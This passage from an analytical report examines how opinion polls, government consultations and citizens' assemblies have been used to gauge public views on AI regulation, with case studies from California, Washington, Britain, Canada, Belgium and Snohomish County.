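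A year later he signed Wiener's narrower bill, SB 53, which includes incident reporting and whistleblower protections. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, the bill's authors had narrowed it to meet opponents' concerns. They dropped a requirement for independent audits and raised the revenue at which a company counts as a large developer from $100 million to $500 million. Audits were among the provisions that 62% supported in the joint question. The compromise followed the objections of organised groups more closely than it followed any poll result, as Blumer would have expected.

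### Polls on barring state AI laws

In 2025 the main dispute moved to Washington, where some members of Congress wanted to stop states from regulating AI, a policy known as preemption. That May, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a ten-year ban on state AI laws. Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* (2025) reported that 59% of voters opposed including the ban. The organisation, which was leading a coalition against the ban, also reported that 81% agreed "we shouldn't force states to sit on the sidelines for a full decade". The 59% is the better figure to use because the statement behind the 81% is so loaded.

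Demand Progress' *National AI Toplines* (2025) includes a plainer question, asked in November 2025, when Republicans were considering adding preemption to a military funding bill. The poll found that 52% wanted states to be able to make their own AI laws and 35% did not. Republicans were more divided, at 47% to 41%. Later questions, put only to Democrats, described preemption as a proposal from Donald Trump and some Republicans. Half of these Democrats said they would be more likely to back a primary challenger to a Democratic member of Congress who supported preemption. That result is more useful for putting pressure on undecided members than for learning what voters think about federalism.

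Other opponents of preemption found similar majorities. Tech Oversight Project's *Majority of Americans Question Trump's Cozy Relationship with Big Tech* (2026) reported two-to-one support for state laws in December 2025. In June 2026 the group polled the districts of two members of Congress who were sponsoring a preemption bill, and published the results as *Obernolte and Trahan's Constituents Oppose Their Efforts to Weaken AI Laws* (2026). Butler and Nickerson's experiment in New Mexico, where legislators responded to figures from their own districts, suggests why campaigners poll individual districts.

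People can prefer federal AI rules without wanting to ban state ones. The Chamber's 2024 poll, which seems to support the other side, found that 51% of Californians thought AI policy was best addressed at the federal level and 25% at the state level. But in the Common Sense Media poll, 73% wanted both levels of government to regulate AI. Demand Progress offered a choice between a single national standard and a federal minimum that states could add to, and 53% chose the minimum and 34% the single standard. When AIPI and Ball asked Californians what should happen if Congress remained inactive, 47% wanted the state to take the lead and 34% wanted to leave regulation to the federal government.

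Opposition to preemption is therefore better established than support for SB 1047 was, because polls find it with plain wording as well as loaded wording. The size of that opposition is less certain. Public Citizen's *Years of Polling Shows Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI* (2026) collects dozens of favourable results from campaigners and from independent pollsters such as Gallup and Pew, and concludes that voters "overwhelmingly oppose AI's development and deployment". Its own list doesn't support that conclusion. In one Ipsos poll on the list, 66% thought AI development needed to slow down, but 76% thought people needed to keep up with it.

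### Political money and the Bores poll

By 2026, AI companies' executives and investors were funding election campaigns. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that two rival networks of political committees, Leading the Future and Public First, spent $50.7 million in that year's congressional primaries. Leading the Future's donors included OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave to Public First, which wants tighter regulation. The two networks spent $21.3 million of the total on one candidate, Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the state's AI safety law and was running for Congress.

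The two networks also had rival polls of Bores's primary. In March, Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race* reported that Public First's poll had Bores in the lead with 20%, while Leading the Future's had him third with 11%. A poll for another candidate also gave him 11%. Bores lost, but this does not prove Public First's poll wrong, because voters' choices can shift after March. Pollsters in a primary know that the votes will later be counted, whereas there will be no such count of the voters who supported SB 1047.

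The committees became much more cautious after the primaries. Sledge found that by late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Observers told him the committees had realised how unpopular AI had become. That is plausible, though one of the observers worked for Public Citizen, which campaigns against the industry.

In September Bores launched a nonprofit called Who Decides, which had raised $10 million to help groups trusted by Democrats agree on an AI agenda. He told Gioino (2026), in *Give the American people a say in how AI develops*, that with AI "even the questions that are being asked are up for grabs". He also said 80% of Americans wanted more regulation, but Gioino pointed out that Annenberg's figure was 65%.

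The new organisation's poll of 1,502 registered voters came out the next day. In *The public wants a say in AI development*, Gold (2026) reports that voters in both parties thought the American public, rather than billionaires in Silicon Valley, should decide the future of AI. If the question offered that choice, the result is unsurprising. Voters who agreed could also have had different ways of deciding in mind, such as electing a new Congress, holding a referendum or convening a citizens' assembly.

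A sponsor's polls do not always exaggerate its case. In the Bores poll, AI came last on a list of 13 issues that voters said they cared about. Gold reports that half of the voters in that poll thought AI was moving too fast, a lower share than the 64% that AP-NORC found that month. In AIPI's July 2024 poll, 47% said that a legislator's support for SB 1047 would make no difference to their vote.

### What disclosure rules would have caught

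The code of AAPOR, the survey researchers' association, requires members to say who paid for a survey and who carried it out. They must also publish the exact wording of the questions, including earlier questions likely to affect the answers, and explain how they recruited and weighted the sample. Members of the British Polling Council must publish the full tables within two working days of a result appearing. These are professional rules rather than laws, and firms that belong to neither body can ignore them.

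Applying the rules would have caught some of the faults in the SB 1047 polls. Rosenblatt's memo does not name the Chamber as the sponsor or describe the online panel or the weighting. David Binder Research's summary does not name its sponsor either. The Chamber also gave its result to a Politico newsletter before publishing the full poll, so the newsletter's readers could not check the wording at first.

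But the push question itself would have met the AAPOR code's disclosure requirement, because Rosenblatt's memo prints it in full, along with the earlier question about jobs. The code also forbids methods that researchers know to be misleading, but enforcing that rule requires proving that the pollster knew. Publishing the wording helped because a journalist obtained it and compared it with the bill. Many newsletter readers would have seen only the percentages.

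Disclosure rules also do little to stop sponsors from choosing which results to publicize. AIPI published the full results of its July poll but could still headline the 59% and leave the 47% out of its press release. A sponsor can also commission several polls and release only the one it likes. Registering the questions publicly before the interviews begin, as medical researchers do with trials, would make both practices easier to spot, but a campaign fighting over a bill has little reason to do this voluntarily.

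## Open consultations on AI policy

A government department or regulator opens a consultation by publishing a proposal or a list of questions, with a deadline for replies. Officials then sort the answers and publish a response, usually with a summary of what people wrote. Respondents can explain themselves at length and attach evidence, which few polls allow. But respondents select themselves, so their answers cannot show how common a view is in the country. Governments have still used consultations on AI to claim they know what their citizens want.

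### Reasons rather than votes

Legally, consultations exist to gather information and arguments, and officials do not have to count the comments. In the United States, the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires federal agencies to publish most proposed rules, accept written comments, consider them and explain the final rule, a process known as notice-and-comment. Courts expect the agency to answer every significant comment, meaning one that could require a change to the rule if it is correct, and they can strike down the rule if the agency did not. One letter that identifies an error in the agency's calculations can therefore carry more legal weight than a million letters that only express opposition.

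Comments affect the text of rules. *DOCKET* (2026), a dataset of American rulemaking, links 42.3 million comments to the rules they addressed. Commenters brought specialised knowledge about a third of the time, and when agencies rewrote a provision, they adopted commenters' wording in 11% to 26% of cases. These figures cover all commenters, from private individuals to industry lawyers.

British law is looser, since no general statute obliges ministers to consult, though a particular law, a promise or an established practice can. When a public body does consult, the courts apply four principles from a 1985 case, *Gunning*. The body must consult while it can still change its mind, give people enough information to respond intelligently, allow them enough time, and consider the responses conscientiously. It does not have to answer every significant point. In the European Union, the founding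 treaty requires the Commission to consult "parties concerned", but the details are mostly in the Commission's own guidelines. In November 2025 the European Ombudsman criticised the Commission for departing from those guidelines on several urgent proposals, but an ombudsman cannot overturn a law.

### Three consultations on AI

The United States, the United Kingdom and Canada each held a consultation on AI policy in 2025 and received between 10,000 and 12,000 submissions.

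| | United States | United Kingdom | Canada |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Question | Which actions would sustain American AI dominance? | Which of four options should govern AI training on copyright works? | How should Canada adopt AI, build an AI industry and earn public trust? |
| Open | 6 February to 15 March 2025 | 17 December 2024 to 25 February 2025 | 1 to 31 October 2025 |
| Submissions | 10,068 after removal of duplicates | 11,520 | Over 11,300 |
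| Respondents | Over 9,000 individuals and 755 organisations | Mostly creators and rights holders | 83% individuals, 17% for organisations |
| Analysis | Officials published the comments, and outsiders analysed them | About 80 officials, without AI | Four language models, with human reviewers |
| Outcome | A plan that did not mention the individuals' main concern | The government dropped its preferred option but did not adopt the most popular one | A strategy that cites the consultation as support |

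The American consultation was a request for information to help the White House write its AI Action Plan. It did not propose a rule, so officials had no duty to answer the comments. NITRD, the federal research-coordination office that helped run it, describes the plan's purpose as sustaining America's AI dominance and sparing companies "unnecessarily burdensome requirements". Anyone who wanted stricter rules therefore had to start by disputing that purpose.

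The White House (2025) announced the result under a headline crediting the "American Public" with more than 10,000 comments. *AI in every home*, from the International Association of Privacy Professionals, compared the comments with the plan. It found that nearly all of the individuals who commented worried about AI companies infringing copyright, which the plan did not mention. The plan also left out a federal privacy law and guardrails for high-risk uses, both of which many organisations wanted. It included other popular requests, such as AI education and investment in the electricity grid, but its campaign against "woke AI" had been a priority for only a few of the organisations.

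Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Voice Counts?*, used software to identify the topics in the submissions and in the plan, and concluded that the plan mainly reflects the concerns of the private sector. This does not prove that companies' submissions shaped the plan, because the administration had committed itself to AI dominance before it requested comments. Companies that shared this goal would have seen their topics in the plan even if nobody had read their submissions.

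### Eighty-one per cent for an option the government did not adopt

The British consultation asked a narrower question and gave respondents a set of options. The government preferred a new copyright exception that would let developers train AI on any work they could lawfully access unless the rights holder had opted out. *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a progress statement from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), reported which options people chose on the online form. The UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) added the preferences of those who replied by email.

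| Option | Online form only | With emails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Require a licence in all cases (option 1) | 88% | 81% |
| Leave the law unchanged (option 0) | 7% | 10% |
| Allow training unless the rights holder opts out (option 3, the government's preference) | 3% | 3% |
| Allow training with no opt-out (option 2) | 0.5% | "Very low" |

These figures describe the views of those who replied. Most responses came from the creative industries, which strongly favoured licences, while most technology companies that replied favoured one of the two exceptions.

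In March 2026 the government announced that it no longer preferred the opt-out exception. It cited the strong opposition, gaps in the economic evidence and unsettled law abroad. But it did not adopt option 1 either. It decided to gather more evidence and leave copyright law unchanged until it was confident that a reform would work. Respondents stopped the proposal, at least for a time, but did not get to choose its replacement. This is consistent with the idea that comments are not votes, although the government might have felt freer to press on if the 11,520 responses had been evenly divided.

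While the consultation was open, copyright became a major subject of parliamentary debate on a data bill. The resulting Act required the government to report on all four options by 18 March 2026.

### Canada's thirty-day sprint

In the consultation on its next AI strategy, Canada asked 26 questions, mostly about how to speed up adoption, support Canadian companies, build infrastructure and earn public trust. *Engagements on Canada’s Next AI Strategy* (2026), a summary by Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), the industry department, reports 64,600 answers, or fewer than six per participant. ISED's web page, *Engagements on Canada’s next AI strategy*, says 35% of participants came from information technology and cybersecurity. According to the full summary, only 1,860 participants named a sector, so the 35% is a share of that group, which was about a sixth of all participants.

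More than 160 organisations and experts objected while the consultation was still open. Their letter, *Civil Society and Human Rights Groups Reject “National Sprint” on AI Strategy*, published by the British Columbia Civil Liberties Association, asked for three more months and a more representative expert task force. In *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation*, the law professor Teresa Scassa calls the timelines unrealistic. The task force was supposed to report within about a month, but its reports came out only in February, while the public got no extension.

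The objectors then set up their own People's Consultation. BCCLA's *Civil society launches People’s Consultation on AI today* (2026) complained that the official questions had put economic benefits ahead of AI's harms and that AI was assessing the answers. The People's Consultation gave local groups a guide for holding their own discussions and drew 65 submissions, which the organisers sent to the prime minister and two other ministers on 30 March, according to Future of Good's *People’s Consultation on AI attracts 65 submissions to feds*. One, from the Canadian Muslim Lawyers Association, proposed mandatory equity and human rights assessments for AI systems in the public sector. The gap between 65 and 11,300 matters little for a consultation, since a single submission is enough to put forward a good proposal. But people chose to take part in this consultation too, probably because they were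 already worried, so it is no better a measure of what Canadians think.

ISED's *Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, released in June 2026, calls its combination of openness to AI and candour about its risks "exactly the pragmatic and prudent approach Canadians told us they wanted", and cites the 11,000 submissions. The department's own summary partly supports this claim, reporting calls for caution and for Canadian control of AI. But it also describes respondents as divided, mentions many who wanted strict regulation of generative AI, and gives no figures for any of these views. The department could accurately have written only that some respondents wanted such an approach. Ha (2026), in *PM Carney government’s AI strategy pledges thousands of jobs, lacks safety details*, found the strategy thin on safety.

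### Who turns up

Self-selection probably skewed the Canadian response by region and age. Of the 3,132 participants who gave a location, 7.6% were in Quebec, which has more than a fifth of Canada's population. Only 5% of those who gave their age were 65 or older.

A study of AI consultations in three countries found that none of the countries had made much effort to attract diverse responses. DataGovHub's *Spreadsheets for Public Concerns about AI are Getting Lost in Translation* reports that less than 1% of the population took part in each consultation, and that policymakers did not appear responsive to those who did. The full paper, *Lost in Translation* (2025), reports that individuals sent 36% of the submissions in Australia. Low participation is a weak criticism on its own, since a good poll reaches a far smaller share of the population.

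Individuals also tend to write less, which can count against them. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) examined the evidence that commenters gave to American agencies in 40 proceedings related to AI. To find substantive comments, the researchers dropped attachments shorter than two pages, which removed 10,452 comments, about 80% of them from individuals, and left 2,664. The filter is reasonable in a study of evidence, but an official who used it to save time would hear mostly from organisations.

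Organised campaigns help individuals to respond by giving them a text to send. More than 3,000 of the British responses followed templates circulated by interested groups. Officials counted each as a separate response, whereas the American office removed duplicates before publishing. Counting the copies made little difference to the British result. If 3,000 template responses all backed option 1, excluding them would lower its support from 81% to about 74%. People who send a template may sincerely hold the view it expresses, but repeated copies give officials no new arguments.

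### Comments from people who never wrote them

Forged comments are a more serious problem than templates. The largest known case began in 2017, when the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites. The FCC received more than 22 million comments, and New York's Attorney General concluded in 2021 that nearly 18 million were fake. A campaign for repeal, funded by broadband companies, had produced about 8.5 million of them, using marketing firms that mostly invented people's consent. A 19-year-old student had used software to submit another 7.7 million in favour of net neutrality under made-up names.

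Ryan Singel, a researcher at Stanford, had isolated about 800,000 comments that did not match any form letter and found that 99.7% of them opposed the repeal. The FCC was not bound by the millions of comments on either side and went ahead with the repeal. In 2019 a federal appeals court upheld most of the decision but sent part of it back because the FCC had not properly considered the effect on public safety, a concern that Santa Clara County in California and others had raised.

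Forgery still attributes statements to real people who didn't make them, wastes officials' time and lets campaigners claim support they don't have. It may also work better on elected officials than on judges. In June 2025 the board that regulates air quality in the Los Angeles area, many of whose members are local politicians, narrowly rejected rules to phase down gas heaters after receiving more than 20,000 opposing messages. The Los Angeles Times reported in 2026 that the messages had come through CiviClick, which markets an AI-powered advocacy platform. When the regulator's staff contacted a small number of the supposed senders, at least three replied that they had not written the messages. Other senders may have approved theirs, and nobody has shown that the campaign changed the vote.

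Language models make such campaigns harder to detect because they can write thousands of comments that all differ, so removing duplicates no longer works. The main check then becomes the sender's identity, as it is for AI agents that answer surveys. But strict identity checks could also deter people with good reason to stay anonymous, such as employees criticising their own industry.

Honest users of AI may also submit views that are not quite their own. *DOCKET* asked language models how proposed rules should change and compared the answers with real comments. The models mostly made the points that government bodies and industry had made, and rarely those of unions, advocacy groups or individuals. Telling a model to write as a particular kind of person did not change this. A nurse who asks a chatbot to draft a comment on hospital AI could therefore send in the hospital industry's arguments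 unless she supplies her own.

### Letting language models sort the answers

Officials also use language models to read the responses. Canada used models from Cohere, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and published its summary in about three months, which the department called "thorough, unbiased reporting in record time". The British government promised that people would read every response to its copyright consultation without AI, which meant roughly 144 responses for each of the 80 officials. The first figures appeared nearly ten months after the consultation closed.

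Little published evidence supports that description. *We ran the numbers on Canada's AI consultation*, by the Canadian technology news site BetaKit, reports that the department required the system to put at least 90% of responses in the right category. But the department did not disclose its prompts or how it measured success.

A program that classifies responses with 90% accuracy can still distort the count for a minority concern. Suppose 500 of 10,000 responses raise an issue, and the program is right about 90% of those that raise it and 90% of those that don't. It will find 450 of the 500 but wrongly flag 950 of the other 9,500, for a total of 1,400, almost three times the true number. Real systems sort responses into many categories, which spreads the errors out, but a single accuracy figure does not show which categories they fall in.

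BetaKit searched the answers for keywords itself. Words about economic benefits appeared in 35.6% of entries and words about harms in 34.6%, a balance the official summary did not show. The method is crude, since it counts "privacy" as a concern about harm even when the writer thinks privacy rules have gone too far. But anyone can dispute the result, because BetaKit explained its method and the department had published the answers.

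Another check covered the expert task force's 32 reports, which the department had analysed in the same way. In *An Illusion of Consensus*, law professor Michael Geist (2026) found that the government's summary had softened the experts' criticism and hidden their disagreements. Nearly all of them thought public trust was essential, but some wanted regulation quickly while others warned that broad rules would hurt Canadian companies. The summary presented trust as a settled goal. Geist relied on AI summaries himself, and his comparison cannot show whether the models or the officials who edited their output were responsible. It does show that sorting the reports correctly is not enough, because a program could file every one of them under "trust" without error and still leave out the disagreements.

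Human experts also disagree about how to sort responses. The British government used its sorting program, Consult, on more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry. In the government's test of the program, two groups of experts agreed with each other about a response's theme 55% of the time, and agreed with the program's choice 83% of the time. The comparison may overstate the program's accuracy, since accepting a plausible label is easier than arriving at the same one independently. A fairer test would have experts label a random sample without seeing the program's answers, with the errors published by theme and type of respondent.

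*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), a proposal for American agencies, suggests using AI to group comments by the issues they raise. Form letters would count as a sign of how much people care, but not as independent technical evidence, and agencies would disclose the weights they used. This approach fits the legal purpose of comments better than a single total. If an agency published the groups, people could also hold it to account for each objection it left unanswered.

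### What a random sample would miss

Consultations are good at finding people whom a poll would very likely miss. Suppose one adult in 10,000 has the specialist knowledge to spot a flaw in a proposal. A random sample of 1,000 adults has only about a 10% chance of including one of them (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰). An open consultation can attract many of them, because they have a reason to come forward.

The British consultation revealed several such flaws. Creators argued that the opt-out would be unworkable for an individual with a large body of work, which might be copied all over the internet. Several AI developers worried that if opting out were easy, so many people would do it that the exception would be of little use. Respondents also asked what would happen if one co-author opted out and another did not. OpenAI warned that it might have to repeat its legal checks before each training run. Others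 corrected the government's description of foreign law, pointing out that Japan's supposedly broad exception does not cover uses that unreasonably harm copyright owners. A poll might have shown majority support for the opt-out as a sensible compromise without exposing any of these problems.

An open invitation reaches only the affected people who hear about it and recognise that it concerns them. The British government acknowledged that the AI users who replied might not reflect the full range of sectors using AI. It also held roundtables and set up expert working groups with more than 50 members in total. Such meetings can include people who did not respond, but officials choose whom to invite.

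## Citizens' assemblies and other randomly selected panels

A minipublic starts with a lottery, so officials do not handpick the participants and people with a stake in the matter cannot simply turn up. The two best-known kinds are the citizens' assembly, a larger and longer minipublic that produces written recommendations, and the Deliberative Poll, whose members answer the same survey before and after discussion. Both depend on people agreeing to take part, and most of those invited do not.

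### From 16,200 letters to nine messages

Belgium held the rotating presidency of the Council of the European Union in the first half of 2024, and its foreign ministry, FPS Foreign Affairs, convened a citizens' panel on AI. The ministry chose the subject itself, according to its website. The Belgian presidency's final report on the panel, *A Citizens’ View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU* (2024), describes the process in enough detail for readers to follow it from start to finish.

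The organisers drew 16,200 names from a commercial database of three million residents, about a quarter of the population, so most Belgians had no chance of receiving a letter. Half of the letters went to people in less favourable social and economic circumstances, who volunteer less often, and the organisers also invited extra people aged 16 to 24. In all, 1,170 people (7.2%) signed up, more than the organisers had expected.

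A second lottery then picked 60 of the volunteers, balancing the group by language, region, age, sex, social and economic situation, origin and right to vote. The group matched its targets closely on most of these but less well on education. Ten of the 60 members (17%) had no education beyond lower secondary school, against a target of 22%. Each member received €320, and the organisers paid for childcare and for hotel rooms for those who lived far from Brussels. All 60 came to the first meeting, and only three dropped out later.

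The panel met for three weekends between February and April. It began with demonstrations of 15 uses of AI, in fields such as health and defence, because the organisers thought an opening lecture would set the terms of the debate. Members wrote down their questions, and experts answered them the next day. Members also chose the themes for the second weekend. That weekend, they moved between small groups led by facilitators and discussed what they would and would not want from AI in areas such as work, education and the climate.

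On the last weekend, another set of experts criticised the draft, and the members revised it. They then voted on whether each message should go into the report for the Belgian government and the EU. Every message passed almost unanimously. One member objected to making polluters pay for AI's environmental costs, because it is hard to say whether the polluter is the developer or the user.

The panel produced nine messages, such as that AI should help people at work without replacing them. *Citizen Panel on Artificial Intelligence*, a page by Missions Publiques, one of the three firms that ran the panel, describes the result as a "citizen vision" rather than a list of recommendations. The organisers asked for a vision because they expected detailed proposals to go out of date quickly, but it is hard to tell whether a government has followed messages this general.

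### How the second lottery divides the chances

Balancing a group means giving some volunteers a better chance than others. Suppose 200 people volunteer for 40 seats. Of these, 160 have a degree and 40 do not, although 60% of the population has no degree. The organisers could do any of the following:

| Seats reserved for people without a degree | Chance for a volunteer without a degree | Chance for a volunteer with a degree |
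| --- | --- | --- |
| None (a simple lottery, which fills about 8 of the seats with them) | 20% | 20% |
| 16 | 40% | 15% |
| 24 (matches the population) | 60% | 10% |

Most organisers accept unequal chances, because a simple lottery among volunteers would reproduce the imbalance among those who came forward.

Real panels have to meet quotas on several characteristics at once, and the algorithm used to meet them also affects each volunteer's chance of selection. For example, a panel of two might need one man and one woman, and one younger and one older person. The volunteers are one younger woman, one older man, nine older women and nine younger men. The younger woman can serve only with the older man, while the others can form 81 pairs. If a program picks at random from these 82 pairs, which all meet the quotas, the younger woman and the older man each have a 1 in 82 chance of selection,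 or about 1%, and everyone else has a 9 in 82 chance, or about 11%. If the program instead gives the younger woman and older man a 10% chance as a pair and divides the other 90% equally among the 81 other pairs, all 20 volunteers have a 10% chance.

Bailey Flanigan, Paul Gölz and colleagues designed a program for selecting panels by lottery in *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (2021). It raises the lowest chance of selection that any volunteer has as far as the quotas allow, then the next lowest, and so on. On data from real assemblies, it gave the volunteers least likely to be chosen a much better chance than a program then in wide use did, with the same quotas. Volunteers often can't all have equal chances, because meeting the quotas requires choosing a larger share of the volunteers from groups that rarely volunteer.

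### Recommendations or percentages

The political scientist James Fishkin devised the Deliberative Poll in 1988 to find out what the public would think if it had a good chance to consider an issue. A typical poll brings several hundred people together for a weekend. They read briefing material, discuss it in small groups and question experts who disagree with one another, but they do not have to reach agreement. The results show the percentage of participants who held each view before and after the discussions. Meta has used this format for its forums on AI.

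A citizens' assembly produces a text, and its members usually vote on each part. They can propose things the commissioner had not thought of, whereas members of a Deliberative Poll can only answer the survey's questions. That leaves the Deliberative Poll open to Bourdieu's complaint about who chooses the questions. But its members answer the survey privately, which reduces the pressure to go along with the group. Its larger sample also makes the percentages more informative. If both groups were simple random samples, the margin of error would be about 4 points for a poll of 500 people and 15 points for an assembly of 40.

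### Three exercises on AI

Public bodies in Belgium, Britain and the United States have each put questions about AI to panels of this kind.

| | Belgium, 2024 | Britain, 2019 | Snohomish County, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Members | 60 | Two juries of 18 | 40 chosen, 29 finished |
| Question | How should AI develop in Europe, and what should Europe focus on for the next five years? | When should an AI system explain its decisions, even if that makes it less accurate? | How should the county government use AI? |
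| Length | Six days | Five days per jury | Six days, about 40 hours |
| Output | Nine general messages | Votes on four scenarios, with reasons | 35 recommendations |
| Uptake | Too late for the EU's AI Act | The regulator used the findings in its guidance | The council received the report |

EU negotiators had agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, two months before the Belgian panel first met, so its members could not influence the law that mattered most at the time. According to a notice from Press Club Brussels, there was a gap between the Act and the members' concerns, particularly about deepfakes and AI's effect on the environment. The panel could still inform later policy because its question extended five years ahead.

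The British juries considered a much narrower question. The Information Commissioner's Office, which regulates data protection, commissioned them with a publicly funded health research centre in Manchester. The organisers chose jurors from a pool of volunteers to resemble the population. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, by Sabine van der Veer and colleagues (2021), reports that jurors preferred the more accurate system for diagnosing strokes and matching kidneys to patients, even if nobody could explain its decisions. For recruitment and criminal justice, they thought explanations mattered at least as much as accuracy. The regulator's 2020 guidance, written with the Alan Turing Institute, tells organisations to consider the context when they decide what to explain. Of the three cases, this is probably the clearest example of an institution using a panel's findings,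 and it helped that the regulator was already writing guidance on that question.

### What happened in Snohomish County

New America's figure of 40 residents is the number selected. Only 32 came on the first day and 29 took part in the final recommendations, according to Barrett and Greene's *A New Way to Hear from the Public*. The National Civic League's programme Civic Genius mailed 15,000 letters and used a selection tool called Panel to draw a representative group, according to the League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI*. The 40 people selected were therefore representative, but the 29 who voted may not have been.

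Members voted anonymously on their phones, and a recommendation needed 80% to pass. Proposals with between 50% and 80% went into the report as having "broad support". The 35 that passed included telling residents when they are dealing with an AI system, leaving final decisions to humans, and setting up an oversight board of experts, residents and county employees. KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026) reports that a proposal to use AI as a tool for employees, and not to replace whole departments or types of job, failed with 79%. If all 29 members voted, that was 23 votes, and one more would have been enough to pass it. Even for a simple random sample of 29, a result of 79% has a margin of error of about 15 points, so the vote does not show that the county's residents supported this proposal less than those that passed.

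The county council had voted 3–1 in July 2025 to use the process. An editorial in the local newspaper, the Herald's *Help the county write rules for AI’s robots* (2026), told readers to expect the council to say which proposals it would adopt and why. Members presented their report on 8 July 2026 (Mehr Demokratie, *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government*), and the council recognised their work (Richmond 2026, *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly’s work on AI*). News coverage up to early December shows no vote to adopt any of the 35 recommendations. Jared Mead, one of the two councilmembers who championed the assembly, had said in June that merely filing the recommendations away would be a disappointment. He told Sanford (2026, *Citizens work together to come up with their county’s AI policies*) that the council probably could not adopt them all.

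The council did act on a related subject about two weeks before it received the report, when it paused data centre development for at least six months (Richmond, 2026, *Snohomish County Council approves emergency data center moratorium*). The pause, under the council's *Emergency Ordinance No. 26-026* (2026), covers the parts of the county outside its cities. Nothing suggests that the assembly prompted it. Some assembly members had complained that facilitators cut short their discussion of data centres and the environment.

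### Whether discussion changes people's minds

The Belgian organisers gave members the same questionnaire at the start and the end. On a five-point scale, average agreement with "I trust artificial intelligence" rose from 2.6 to 3.8, and agreement that AI threatens employment fell from 2.9 to 1.5. The organisers had no control group, so these large changes may have come from the discussions, the demonstrations, or news that members would have seen anyway.

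In 2019, Fishkin and colleagues brought more than 500 American voters to Texas for a long weekend to discuss five national issues, while a control group answered the same survey questions without attending (*Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, 2021). The views of Republicans and Democrats who attended moved much closer together. Among Republicans, for example, support for admitting fewer refugees fell from about two-thirds to about one-third. The control group makes it unlikely that outside events caused these changes. But people who will give up a long weekend to discuss politics may also be more willing than others to change their minds.

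Cynthia Farrar and colleagues (2010) avoided that difficulty in *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects*, an experiment within a Deliberative Poll in New Haven, Connecticut. Everyone had agreed to attend, and the researchers decided at random which of two local issues people discussed first. They could compare people who had discussed an issue with those who had not reached it yet. Discussion changed views on sharing tax revenue between towns, which few people had thought about, more than views on expanding the airport, a familiar local dispute. This suggests that discussion would change opinions about an unfamiliar AI proposal, such as a licensing scheme, more than general feelings about the technology.

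People also learn from such events. In a 2006 experiment, Kevin Esterling, Michael Neblo and David Lazer arranged for twelve members of Congress to discuss immigration online with randomly drawn groups of constituents. Constituents who were given the chance to take part became better informed, mainly because they paid more attention to the subject outside the sessions. People who knew little about politics beforehand gained as much as those who knew a lot.

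Evidence on how long the effects last is thinner. About a year after the Texas weekend, Fishkin and colleagues found that participants still differed from the control group in how they intended to vote and how they had voted. The researchers attribute this to greater political engagement. Ramon van der Does and Vincent Jacquet (2023) reviewed 60 studies of the wider effects of minipublics, including long-term effects on participants, and judged the evidence for most of these effects tentative. A commissioner can reasonably treat the final vote as the members' view at the end of the process, but should not assume they would all vote the same way two years later.

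### Who accepts the invitation

Nearly 93% of the Belgians who received a letter did not sign up. The quotas corrected for some of the differences between volunteers and everyone else, but not for how much people cared about AI. Jessica Rhodes, who works at an elementary school, told KNKX that she joined the Snohomish assembly because she was "very against AI". Dhruv Raithatha, a software engineer, joined because he hoped to help the county use AI well. If people with strong views are more likely to volunteer, a group can match the population on age and education and still overrepresent them. The Literary Digest's 1936 poll failed mainly because of this kind of bias.

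Most people approached for a survey also don't take part, but self-selection is probably a bigger problem for assemblies because they take several weekends rather than a few minutes. Payment and childcare help interested people who otherwise couldn't make the time, but do less to bring in people who distrust government or find the subject dull.

Organisers can also balance the group by opinion. Climate Assembly UK, which six House of Commons committees commissioned in 2019, chose its 108 members partly by how concerned they were about climate change, using a national poll as the benchmark. An assembly on AI could do the same with a question about AI's expected effects. In French-speaking Switzerland, researchers surveyed 734 residents alongside an assembly of 40 people that made 20 proposals on AI, according to the EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026). Such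 a survey provides a benchmark if the assembly members answer the same questions. However, every added quota makes volunteers' chances of being selected less equal.

### Who briefs the members and runs the discussion

Members of a minipublic usually know little about the subject at first, so the people who brief them have a lot of influence. Petit and Oleart (2026) observed the Belgian panel and an earlier European one on virtual worlds. In *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy*, they argue that both panels built support for existing EU policy, which technology companies had already shaped through lobbying. They define "citizenwashing" as creating an illusion of public involvement in a decision without seriously considering what the public contributes. They note that both panels introduced the technology through demonstrations that resembled a trade show and reached conclusions that largely matched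 the EU's plans to invest in it.

Some details in the Belgian report support their concern. One of the seven members of the oversight committee worked for Microsoft, as did two of the speakers and experts the organisers consulted. The organisers also tested Microsoft software for transcribing and summarising some of the discussions. They called the technology "already highly effective", although laptop recordings had proved unreliable. Petit and Oleart describe the transcription test as unsuccessful.

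But the members sent messages that a technology company would not have written, warning that monopolies put too much power in the hands of a few firms and suggesting a tax on robots as one way to pay for retraining. Petit and Oleart also accept that agreement between a panel and existing policy is not a problem in itself. Their evidence shows that the organisers framed AI favourably, but it is harder to know what the members would have concluded under a different framing. To find out, a commissioner would have to brief two groups differently and compare the results. Running two juries with the same briefing, as the British regulator did, can show whether another group would reach the same conclusions, but not whether the briefing biased both.

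The dispute in Snohomish County was mostly about what the organisers left out. Jillian Youngblood, who directs Civic Genius, defended the facilitators, saying they had to keep members to the question the council had asked. Rhodes and a few others wrote environmental recommendations in their own time, and the facilitators eventually agreed to append them to the report. The county executive also kept staff away to protect the assembly's independence, so members wrote rules for county employees without being able to question any. They did hear from the chief executive of Civic Marketplace, a government procurement company. Barrett and Greene, who wrote their favourable account of the assembly in partnership with that company, quote him at length.

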